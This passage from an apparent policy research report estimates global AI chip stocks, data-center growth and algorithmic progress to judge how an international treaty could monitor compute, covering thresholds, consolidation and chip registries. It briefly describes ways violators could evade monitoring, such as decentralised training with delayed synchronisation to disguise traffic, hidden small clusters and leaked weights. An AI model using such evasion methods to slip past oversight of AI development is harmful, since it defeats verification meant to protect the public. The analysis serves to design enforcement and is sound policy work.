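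The reply is fairly convincing for sites with a few thousand H100e. It is much weaker at 100 H100e, where the cooling equipment looks like an ordinary air conditioner and a sharper camera wouldn't help. Clues would have to come from people or sales records, and an agency that had them might be reluctant to show other countries how it got them. Outward signs are practically useless at the MIRI draft's threshold, because three H100 servers exceed it and together draw only about 30 kilowatts.

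## How fast does the number of chips and sites grow?

The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The number of physical chips has grown much more slowly, while the largest sites have grown faster than either.

### Additions and stock

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. It described this as growth in total available capacity, but fitted the trend to the capacity sold each quarter. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) gives a lower rate of 2.5-fold a year for quarterly sales since 2024.

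The two estimates are compatible because the earlier average includes 2023, when the H100 went into mass production and quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

An enforcer has to track the stock of chips, which can grow at a different rate from sales. The table adds up the sales in the database by year and uses the projection of about 50 million H100e for the end of 2026.

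| Year | Added (million H100e) | Growth in additions | Stock at year end (million H100e) | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 | – | 1.6 | – |
| 2024 | 5.1 | 3.9-fold | 6.7 | 4.2-fold |
| 2025 | 13.5 | 2.6-fold | 20.2 | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 (projected) | 30 | 2.2-fold | 50 | 2.5-fold |

The figures for 2024 are somewhat too high because the database has no AMD, Amazon or Huawei chips before that year. For Nvidia and Google alone, additions grew 3.1-fold.

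The stock of chips responds slowly to a change in sales. If annual additions grew at a steady rate, the stock would eventually grow at the same rate. If additions stayed at 30 million H100e a year from now on, the stock would still grow by 60% in 2027. Monitors of a treaty that froze production at its current rate would therefore have to track a growing total for several years.

Nvidia's installed capacity has grown at a similar rate since 2019, about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Measuring capacity in H100e may understate recent growth, because the unit counts only 8-bit operations. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

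### Physical chips

Most of the growth in 2025 came from faster chips. The next table compares the third quarters of 2024 and 2025 for three designers, using the unit estimates that Epoch AI published in January.

| Designer | Chips, Q3 2024 | Chips, Q3 2025 | Change in chips | Change in capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.07 million | 1.03 million | −3% | 2.9-fold |
| Google | 0.56 million | 0.78 million | +40% | 4.4-fold |
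| AMD | 0.14 million | 0.11 million | −20% | 1.2-fold |
| Total | 1.77 million | 1.93 million | +9% | 2.8-fold |

Nvidia shipped slightly fewer chips than a year earlier, but their total capacity almost tripled because Blackwells had replaced most of the H100s and H20s. A registry of individual chips would have had only 9% more new entries from these three companies than the year before.

The pattern seems to have changed in 2026. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their total computing capacity doubled. The average chip was about 1.2 times as fast as in the previous quarter, so most of the growth came from making more chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, attribute part of the worldwide growth in capacity to this jump. However, one quarter of data from one supplier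 doesn't establish a trend. Across all designers, the 13 to 17 million chips projected for 2026 would be 1.3 to 1.7 times the roughly 10 million sold in 2025.

Older chips would make up a much larger share of a registry's entries than of its computing capacity. The roughly 11 million chips sold before 2025 will probably be almost a third of all chips sold by the end of 2026, but have only about 13% of the capacity.

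### Larger sites

Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record rose from about 80,000 H100e at a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus campus in May 2026. At that rate it would have reached 1.4 million by late November, and Colossus 2 had 1.475 million by then. The performance of the leading clusters doubled every nine months between 2019 and early 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

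Epoch AI estimates that the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. The largest site's computing capacity has grown faster, at 3.3-fold a year, so each megawatt supports about 1.4 times as much computing as it did a year earlier.

Construction plans suggest a slower pace after 2026. The largest planned site in the June data is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100e in January 2028. On the seven-month trend, the largest site would have about 5 million by then. Companies may still announce larger projects, but they have little time to complete them by that date, since even a fast build takes more than a year.

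The number of large sites is growing too. Of the 56 sites on the June list, 11 had more than 100,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and 24 did by 11 June, leaving out Zhangbei, whose capacity Epoch AI later revised down. Over the same months, the number above 10,000 H100e rose from 29 to 39. Both dates use the same list, so newly discovered sites don't inflate the growth. But the list focuses on large projects, so these rates probably don't apply to smaller facilities.

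Data centers of all kinds are also getting larger. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* counts 1,297 large data centers run by hyperscale companies (a broader group than the five hyperscalers here). Their number has almost tripled since early 2018, and their total capacity has more than quadrupled. The firm expects another 130 to 140 a year, according to CIO Dive, which is about 10% of the current number. It expects capacity to grow faster than that.

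### Concentrating or spreading

Computing capacity seems to be concentrating slightly in the largest sites. The largest site held about 2% of the world stock in September 2024, 2.3% at the end of 2025 and 3% in late November 2026. The five largest together went from about 8% at the end of 2025 to 10% in November. But the estimate of the current stock has a margin of error of ten million H100e, so the five largest sites could hold anywhere from 8 to 12% of it, and their share may not have changed.

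Two other trends are weaker evidence than they look. Epoch AI's site list covers a growing share of the stock, but largely because researchers have found more sites. The hyperscalers own a growing share of all chips, by Epoch AI's count, but they can spread those chips over more buildings.

Nobody has the data to say how the number of small facilities is changing. Epoch AI generally includes a site only if its computing equipment will eventually draw about 100 megawatts or more, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Small clusters could multiply without gaining share. If they keep a tenth of a stock that grows 2.5-fold, and their average size doesn't change, there will be 2.5 times as many of them. This is the more worrying possibility for an enforcer, because satellites miss small sites.

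### How long chips last

Epoch AI thinks an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, but there is little evidence for this range, and Epoch AI says exact lifetimes are disputed. It adds that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

Epoch AI's sales total still includes retired chips, but so far they barely affect it. Chips sold before 2024 account for 1.6 million H100e, or about 3% of the stock projected for the end of 2026. Newer chips add so much capacity that an Nvidia generation usually falls below half of the company's installed capacity about four years after its introduction, whether or not the old chips are still running.

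Chip lifetimes matter much more if production slows, and they may also get longer. Owners often replace a working chip because a newer one does more computing for the same power and space. If a treaty made new chips scarce, owners would have good reason to keep old ones running until they broke.

### A simple model of the stock

The effect of a cap on the total depends mainly on what happens to production, and a short calculation is enough to show how much:

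next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + production

Suppose the cap begins at the end of 2026, when the stock is 50 million H100e, including 30 million sold that year. Suppose also that each chip retires five years after its sale. The table gives the resulting stock in millions of H100e, with figures for three- and six-year lifetimes in brackets. It splits the growing case in two because growth at the current rate soon becomes impossible.

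| Production after the cap begins | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold every year | 125 (119–125) | 775 (730–780) | 4,800 (4,600–4,900) | 470,000 (450,000–480,000) |
| Grows within supply limits | 116 (110–116) | 410 (370–420) | 1,240 (1,070–1,270) | 18,000 (15,000–18,000) |
| Stays at 30 million a year | 80 (74–80) | 134 (90–139) | 150 (90–180) | 150 (90–180) |
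| Stops | 50 (44–50) | 44 (0–49) | 0 (0–30) | 0 |

The second row assumes that production grows 2.2-fold in 2027 and 1.7-fold a year after that, for reasons given below.

While production grows, chip lifetime barely affects the number of chips to track, because most chips are always new. When production is constant, the stock levels off at yearly production multiplied by lifetime, so a six-year lifetime leaves twice as many chips to track as a three-year one. The level of 2026 sales matters about as much. With a five-year lifetime, the stock levels off at 100 million H100e if 2026 sales are 20 million instead of the assumed 30 million, and at 200 million if they are 40 million.

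In a treaty, "constant production" could mean making the same computing capacity each year, as the table assumes, or the same number of chips. If governments froze the number of chips, and each year's chips were 1.35 times as fast as the last, the stock would reach about 400 million H100e after five years instead of 150 million. The total also depends on when the freeze starts. Sales rose throughout 2026, so freezing them at the rate of that year's last quarter would mean about 40 million H100e a year.

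The bottom row is the least realistic because it assumes that every chip fails at exactly five years old. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year instead, a halt in production would leave 45 million H100e after one year, 36 million after three, 30 million after five and 17 million after ten. No published data support that specific rate, but it seems a better guide than a fixed lifetime when no new chips are replacing the old ones. At that rate, a monitoring body would still have a large stock to track a decade later. Sites would also keep growing for a few months after a halt, as their owners installed chips they had already bought.

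Which case applies depends on the treaty. Governments would halt production only as a last resort, if they couldn't track new chips. A treaty that limited only training would leave production legal, and demand might stay high, because training by the leading developers accounts for a fairly small part of chip use. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025, even counting what they used to serve customers. A training cap on its own is therefore closer to the growing case than to the other two.

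### Packaging, memory and wafers

Chip factories probably can't sustain 2.5-fold annual growth for long. Advanced packaging was the main shortage in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four leading American designers took nearly all of TSMC's output, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded, and high-bandwidth memory became the bottleneck. All three makers of this memory have effectively sold out, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

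Memory is a difficult limit to engineer around because newer chips need more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice the H200's. Memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in the four designers' spending on components between 2024 and 2025.

In 2025, Dean used these limits to estimate a growth rate. He expected packaging and memory output to double each year, but lowered that to 1.65-fold because newer designs are harder to make. Computing power per unit of silicon area also grows about 1.35-fold each year, so the total computing power produced grows 2.2-fold annually.

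Dean expects the supply of silicon wafers to limit chip production after 2027, slowing its growth to about 1.25-fold a year. With the same gain in efficiency, the capacity sold would grow 1.7-fold a year. These are the rates in the second row of the table.

Wafer supply is not yet close to limiting AI chip production. The four designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, and they can outbid phone and computer makers for more. But 2.5-fold annual growth would require about 1.85 times as much silicon each year as the year before. If total wafer output grows by Dean's figure of 15% a year, AI chips would need more than the whole supply by 2030.

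### Power and money

Electricity would run short at about the same time. In late November the sites on Epoch AI's list drew up to 20.4 gigawatts for about 17 million H100e, or 1.2 kilowatts each with cooling and other overheads. The estimates below assume that the power needed per H100e falls by a factor of 1.4 a year, as the records for single sites suggest. If production grew 2.5-fold a year, the chips in service at the end of 2031 would need about 1,400 gigawatts, slightly more than the 1,350 gigawatts of generating capacity that Dean projects for the whole United States in 2027. The supply-limited path would need about 430 gigawatts, still a huge amount to build in five years.

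Funding will probably limit growth sooner. Epoch AI expects yearly spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so growing capacity 2.5-fold a year requires spending to grow 1.9-fold a year. Spending would then reach about $7 trillion in 2029 and $26 trillion in 2031, roughly a quarter of current world output. On the supply-limited path, it would be about $5 trillion in 2031.

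Changing the mix of chips could buy more computing for the same money. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 Google's TPU v6e offered nearly six times as much computing per dollar as an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's GB200 offered 1.8 times as much. This overstates the TPU's advantage, because it uses the price Google pays its supplier and leaves out Google's own design costs. Switching to cheaper chips would also give only a one-time increase in capacity.

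None of this is likely to stop growth in 2027. The hyperscalers' spending has grown about 70% a year, which with the usual gain in cost-effectiveness again gives 2.2-fold growth in capacity. Their spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the second half of 2026, but other investors are now providing money. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion is for a single gigawatt. Broadcom's chief executive has also said its AI business could double in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Broadcom has an interest in sounding confident, but it also has orders from several of the largest buyers on which to base a forecast.

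### The forecast of 100 million H100e

Dean's forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario puts the world stock at 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. The forecast was about 10% below the sales estimate for the end of 2025, and its figure of 40 million for the end of 2026 is at the bottom of the current projected range.

Starting from 50 million H100e, the stock would pass 100 million around the end of September 2027 if production grew 2.5-fold, and a month or two later on the supply-limited path. With constant production, it would not pass 100 million until the second half of 2028. The uncertainty about 2026 also affects the 2027 estimate, so on the supply-limited path the stock could be anywhere between 84 and 148 million H100e at the end of 2027. The forecast therefore looks more likely than not to come true on time, unless a cap or a financial shock cuts production first.

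Dean was further off on the spending and power those chips would require. He expected AI data centers to cost $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but spending is already close to $1 trillion. He also estimated that the 2027 stock would need about 62 gigawatts, but 100 million H100e would need about 100 gigawatts once all of them were running, based on the power use of current sites and the same yearly improvement.

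## What happens to the count when the threshold falls?

Training a model of a given ability takes less computing power every year, so a fixed threshold covers less and less of what its drafters worried about. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a hardware threshold of 10,000 H100e has to drop to 1,000 after about two years and to 16 after about six. The number of facilities above it would grow from a few hundred to somewhere between 10,000 and 110,000, even if nobody made another chip.

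This trend is usually called algorithmic progress, although it also includes better training data. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that it could let someone with a monitored cluster train a dangerous model while staying under the training cap, so the cap has to come down. The hardware threshold has to come down too, because someone with a small unmonitored cluster could train the same model in a reasonable time. Both must fall by the same factor for the enforcer to keep the same warning time.

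### How fast the required compute falls

For several years, the standard estimate was that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of three each year. It comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A 2022 estimate for image recognition was almost the same, at nine months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on a 2024 study and gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

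Several newer estimates are higher, and nearly all are very uncertain. Ho reviewed them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and put his own best guess at tenfold a year. The table combines his list with figures from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

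| Estimate | Yearly reduction in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5- to 64-fold (95%, recalculated on newer data) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3-fold | 2- to 40-fold (95%) |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2-fold, for runs of 10^23 FLOP | none given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9-fold | 3- to 40-fold |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2- to 200-fold (80%) |
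| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold (80%) |

MIRI's estimate, by Aaron Scher, is the highest partly because it measures how quickly other developers catch up. For each of several ability levels, Scher found the models that had reached it with the least compute so far and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average. Estimates for single levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold because each line runs through only a handful of models.

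A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two unusually inefficient models had produced the result. Scher left them out and got estimates of 16- and 44-fold a year. The commenter withdrew the point but still thinks the estimate is too high, because developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks. Newer models also do more of their computation while answering, which a count of training compute misses. Even so, the commenter expected matching one DeepSeek model from September 2025 to take about one-thirteenth as much compute a year later.

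Catching up is also faster because developers can train a small model on a larger one's output, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's ability using 3% of its training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it requires a larger model that already has them. The catch-up rate is therefore somewhat less of a problem for a treaty meant to stop anyone from reaching a new level of ability than for one meant to stop existing abilities from spreading.

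The lower estimates have problems too. Ho's statistical model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's papers estimates. No estimate fully captures gains from post-training, which has become a large part of how developers improve models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that give three- to fourfold a year, but they don't all measure the same thing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) bases its threefold figure on the cost of running models, and another of the three is a guess by the head of Anthropic.

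Threefold is therefore a cautious working figure, towards the slow end of current estimates. The MIRI draft also uses it, although Scher, who co-wrote the draft, estimated 20-fold a month later.

### The count at each step

Scher and Thiergart illustrate the threefold rate with a model that needs 10,000 H100s in 2022 and about 1,000 in 2024. The next table applies that rate to a starting threshold of 10,000 H100e. Its facility counts and ceilings are the earlier estimates for a stock of about 50 million H100e.

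| Threshold (H100e) | Years until needed, at 3-fold a year | At 10-fold a year | AI facilities above it | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 250–700 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 400–2,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 2,000–15,000 | 500,000 |
| 16 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 10,000–110,000 | 3.1 million |

Cutting the threshold from 10,000 to 1,000 H100e only doubles or triples the count, because many of the sites above 1,000 are also above 10,000. The next tenfold cut multiplies the count by five to seven, and so does the last cut, though it is smaller. An enforcer who extrapolated from the treaty's first two years would badly underestimate how much the count would grow over the next four.

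The ceiling, *S* ÷ *T*, rises threefold a year if the stock stays constant. If chip production stopped and a tenth of the chips failed each year, it would rise 2.7-fold a year. If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would rise 7.5-fold a year. Supply limits would soon slow the stock's growth, but two years at that rate would raise the ceiling from 5,000 facilities to about 280,000, compared with 45,000 if the stock stayed constant.

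As the threshold falls from 10,000 to 16 H100e, the ceiling on the number of facilities rises 625-fold, while the estimated count rises only 40- to 160-fold. These counts assume a constant stock of chips. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year and the number of small clusters grew at the same rate, the 400 to 2,000 facilities above 1,000 H100e would become roughly 2,500 to 12,500 by the time the threshold fell to that level.

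A treaty that starts with a lower threshold has less room to reduce it. If the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100e had to fall threefold each year, it would be about 5 H100e after one year, below 2 after two years, and about 1 after two and a half.

### Who comes under monitoring

Nobody has published a breakdown of AI facilities by type of owner at each size, so the best guide is what the chips cost. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100:

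| Threshold (H100e) | Cost of the chips | Owners who would start to come under monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $310 million | Large cloud companies, leading AI developers, some governments |
| 1,000 | $31 million | Smaller cloud companies, national computing centres, a few large firms and universities |
| 100 | $3 million | Many universities, start-ups and ordinary firms |
| 16 | $500,000 | Single laboratories and company departments |
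| 1 | $31,000 | Individuals |

At a high threshold, the monitoring body deals mostly with companies that have compliance departments and already report to regulators. As the threshold falls, it also has to deal with hospitals, banks and physics departments, many of which will never have trained a large model and may not know that a treaty applies to them. At the lowest thresholds, it has to deal with private individuals. Scher and colleagues expect that, if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor such computers, and say it would be morally undesirable to try. The sales monitoring in their draft already starts at a single H100e.

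More owners also mean more ways to cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten note that stealing chips in transit gets easier when a violation needs fewer of them. Secret chip factories would also become more practical, since a violator could use simpler chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think these factories would still be easier to find than the small clusters using their chips.

The threshold could also drop all at once. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run it, as Barnett points out. If the weights of a dangerous model got out, the enforcer would have to watch every cluster able to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody can prove that all copies are gone. The count would then go from the top of the table to the bottom immediately instead of over several years.

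### More efficient chips

Better chips have a different effect from better algorithms. A threshold in H100e still covers the same capacity, but that capacity fits in a smaller building and costs less. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of 16 H100e would fall from $500,000 to about $100,000 in six years.

The two trends reinforce each other. After six years of threefold annual algorithmic progress, a developer would need only 16 H100e for work that once took 10,000, and the hardware would cost about a three-thousandth as much. Individuals might therefore enter the count sooner than the 2025 prices in the table suggest.

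### Training spread over many places

A third trend is training models across multiple sites, so that a model's ability no longer depends on the size of any one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two forms. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant data centers. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their hardware over the internet with nobody in overall control.

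Distributed training by large companies changes the count very little. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each of those sites would be far above every proposed threshold.

Decentralised training is harder to track because each contributor may fall below the threshold. It is possible because computers no longer have to exchange data after every step. In a method called DiLoCo, each computer trains alone for up to 500 steps before sharing its result, which cuts data traffic by a factor of up to about 500. In the INTELLECT-1 run, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues warn that participants could delay the exchange further to disguise the pattern.

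Splitting a training run across eight groups of machines instead of one wastes about a third of the computing, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A rough extrapolation suggests that a run split across 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as one in a single data center. Total compute therefore matters more when training is decentralized, although the size of each site matters less.

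By December 2025, the largest decentralised training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of what the largest models took. They had been growing about 20-fold a year and leading models fivefold, so they would need five and a half years to catch up if both trends held. Epoch AI thinks they probably won't catch up this decade, because volunteers and small companies can't gather enough chips.

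That is reassuring for a cap of 10^27 FLOP but much less so for one of 10^24. The busiest network at the time ran at an effective 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which would reach 10^24 FLOP in 13 days. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once peaked at more than twice that speed. A training network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could reach about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

Two runs from 2026 show how far the method has come. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone could help train over ordinary internet connections. The model performed about as well as similarly sized models trained in single data centers, although the comparison included LLaMA-2-70B, which was nearly three years old by then. *Agora* (2026) reports a run in which 330 contributors, most using consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens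 (pieces of text) in 40 days.

By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the second run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to require approval under the MIRI draft. Yet the whole network did only as much work as about 19 H100s at 40% utilisation. The draft's definition of a cluster would cover the network, but to enforce the rule, inspectors would have to find 330 ordinary-looking homes and offices.

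According to Barnett, a treaty could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower their maximum size, internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, and intelligence agencies could search for the organisers. Searching for the organisers is probably the most practical response to open projects like the two above, since they recruit in public. A secret network of a few dozen sites run by one government would be much harder to catch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that, if distributed training keeps scaling, the physical signs of large training runs could disappear within a decade.

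### Restricting research

The main remedy in the MIRI draft is to stop the required compute from falling. It would restrict four kinds of research: training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, better ways to make AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. An international office would classify each project as banned or allowed under monitoring. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

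Scher and colleagues would also restrict training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would read the code before each run starts. An unknown technique would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research. The resulting models would also show whether AI was still becoming more capable at a given amount of compute. If it was, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately lower the thresholds for 30 days. The United States and China would have to agree to keep them lower after that.

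Enforcement would rely on interviews with researchers, records of where they work, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and whistleblowers. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and Scher and colleagues think a few hundred people are critical to progress. Tracking them would take less work than inspecting every facility above 16 H100e. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If useful ideas can come from that wider group, monitoring researchers would be no easier than inspecting facilities.

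The drafters acknowledge several difficulties. Private companies already hold much of the relevant knowledge, and American courts have never settled whether the government may restrict sensitive information that private citizens produce themselves. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of progress. A similar discovery could make a threshold obsolete before anyone could lower it. Methods outside deep learning might need so little compute that no hardware rule would catch them.

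Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months, but sees further problems with them. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states that keep inspectors out of military data centers would probably also keep them out of secret research programmes. Rules aimed at people would be much less effective if AI systems did the research, which may already be starting to happen. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI sees this as a sign that AI is helping them.

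Koopmanschap and Barten leave to future work how much a research ban would slow the threshold's fall. Even a partly effective ban could help a good deal. If it cut the yearly reduction from threefold to 1.5-fold, a threshold of 10,000 H100e would take about 16 years instead of six to fall to 16 H100e.

### Would a halt slow the fall anyway?

A training cap might slow algorithmic progress even without a research ban, because many improvements show their full benefit only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The total gain from all the improvements studied exceeds 20,000-fold when extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, and nearly all of it comes from two changes.

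Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas may therefore have come from a few old ideas that worked better as companies bought more chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the gains would have been far smaller if training compute hadn't grown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which even a large algorithmic advance achieves little until developers have enough compute to use it.

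At about 10^15 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues found a total gain of only about eightfold. Over the same dozen or so years as the 20,000-fold gain, that is about 1.2-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10,000 H100e would take 35 years to fall to 16 H100e. This is an optimistic extreme, because the runs were a billion times smaller than the MIRI draft's cap and the experiments left out better data and post-training.

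Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says many methods look good in small trials but fail in large ones. The MIRI draft would ban tests above 10^24 FLOP, so some ideas would stay unproven.

Gains from better data may not face the same limit. Ho notes that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. The MIRI draft would let companies keep running existing models, which could write training data for new ones, and would leave experiments below 10^22 FLOP unsupervised. A halt would probably slow the fall noticeably, but an enforcer shouldn't rely on it as a substitute for a research ban. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would slow the fall least, since it leaves developers the most room to scale up.

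The starting level also matters because a low cap leaves a buffer against algorithmic progress, as Scher and colleagues intended. Suppose, for illustration, that the smallest dangerous training run would take 10^26 FLOP today. A cap of 10^24 would stay low enough for about four years at the threefold rate, or two years at the tenfold rate. A cap of 10^25 would last half as long, and one of 10^27 would be too high from the start. But a lower cap requires more monitoring. Because 80 unwatched H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP within a year, enforcing that cap would require the monitoring body to find thousands of small clusters when the treaty began, rather than four years later.

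## How far can consolidation, registries and sampling cut the work?

Moving small clusters into larger facilities could reduce the number of sites above 16 H100e from between 10,000 and 110,000 to between a few hundred and about 2,000. Checking a random sample of chips could replace a full count, although sampling saves far less work at a low threshold than at a high one. Both methods depend on a good registry because they work only on chips whose location is already known.

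### Moving chips into fewer sites

Article V of the MIRI draft gives each country 120 days to find every covered chip cluster on its territory, list the chips and bring them into facilities it has declared to the treaty's technical body. Inspectors monitor this by comparing records, visiting sites and travelling with the chips. After that, no chip may move without the technical body's approval. Countries may not spread their chips over so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and they must consolidate further if the technical body asks. The draft suggests inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

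Most computing capacity would stay where it is. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues would let data centers above 10,000 H100e keep running in place once they have tamper-proof monitoring equipment. Clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move. The appendix has no clear rule for sizes in between.

It also has a slower timetable than Article V. Authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters between 16 and 100 H100e would take up to two years, whereas Article V allows 120 days for all of them. Two years seems more realistic for tens of thousands of small sites, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged approach gives states more chance to hide chips.

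Moving every chip into facilities of exactly 100,000 H100e would leave 200 sites at the end of 2025 and 500 a year later, the same as the earlier ceiling for that size. There would be fewer sites if the larger existing ones stayed as they are. The next table uses the stock of 50 million H100e and the earlier rough estimates of site sizes, and puts all the moved chips into new facilities of 100,000 H100e.

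| Clusters that move | Capacity moved (H100e) | Sites left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10,000–110,000 |
| Below 1,000 H100e | 3.4 million | about 430–2,000 |
| Below 10,000 H100e | 5 million | about 300–750 |
| Below 100,000 H100e | 17–35 million | about 280–400 |

The last row assumes that 50 to 110 sites already exceed 100,000 H100e and hold an average of about 300,000. Nearly all of the reduction comes from moving the tenth of the stock held at the smallest sites. Emptying every site below 100,000 H100e would mean moving three to seven times as much capacity for a fairly small further reduction.

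Even moving the chips in the second row would be a big job. If the chips in small clusters are of average performance, 3.4 million H100e is about 2.4 million chips, or 300,000 eight-chip servers. Running them elsewhere would take about 4 gigawatts, a fifth of what all the sites on Epoch AI's list draw. Scher and colleagues accept that countries might first have to build more data center space, which takes more than a year even when it goes quickly. Countries could meet the 120-day deadline by putting the chips in guarded storage, but the owners couldn't use them until there was space to run them.

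Owners would keep their chips but use them remotely for permitted work, much as cloud customers do now. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too burdensome. It would probably be a bigger problem for a hospital or bank that bought its own servers to keep data in the building. Governments could offer owners cheap electricity in return, or buy the chips outright. At the 2025 price of an H100, buying every cluster below 1,000 H100e would cost about $105 billion, though used chips should be cheaper. In the United States, the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use.

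Scher and colleagues say today's chips aren't secure enough to be left in place and trusted to report on themselves. They see consolidation as the only feasible option at present short of destroying the existing stock. Consolidation also puts a country's chips in known places, where other countries could watch or disable them if that country broke the agreement.

### Following each chip from the factory

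Consolidation leaves fewer sites to track but the same number of chips, about 35 million by the end of 2026. A chip registry would record each chip's location and owner.

The basic procedure comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way to verify limits on AI training. Monitors count the silicon wafers leaving each chip factory, for example by filming key machines. The wafers then travel under secure custody to the plants that cut and package them, and if any go missing, the last holder is responsible. When a finished chip reaches its buyer, its unique ID goes into a shared directory under the buyer's name. The buyer must report any resale or damage.

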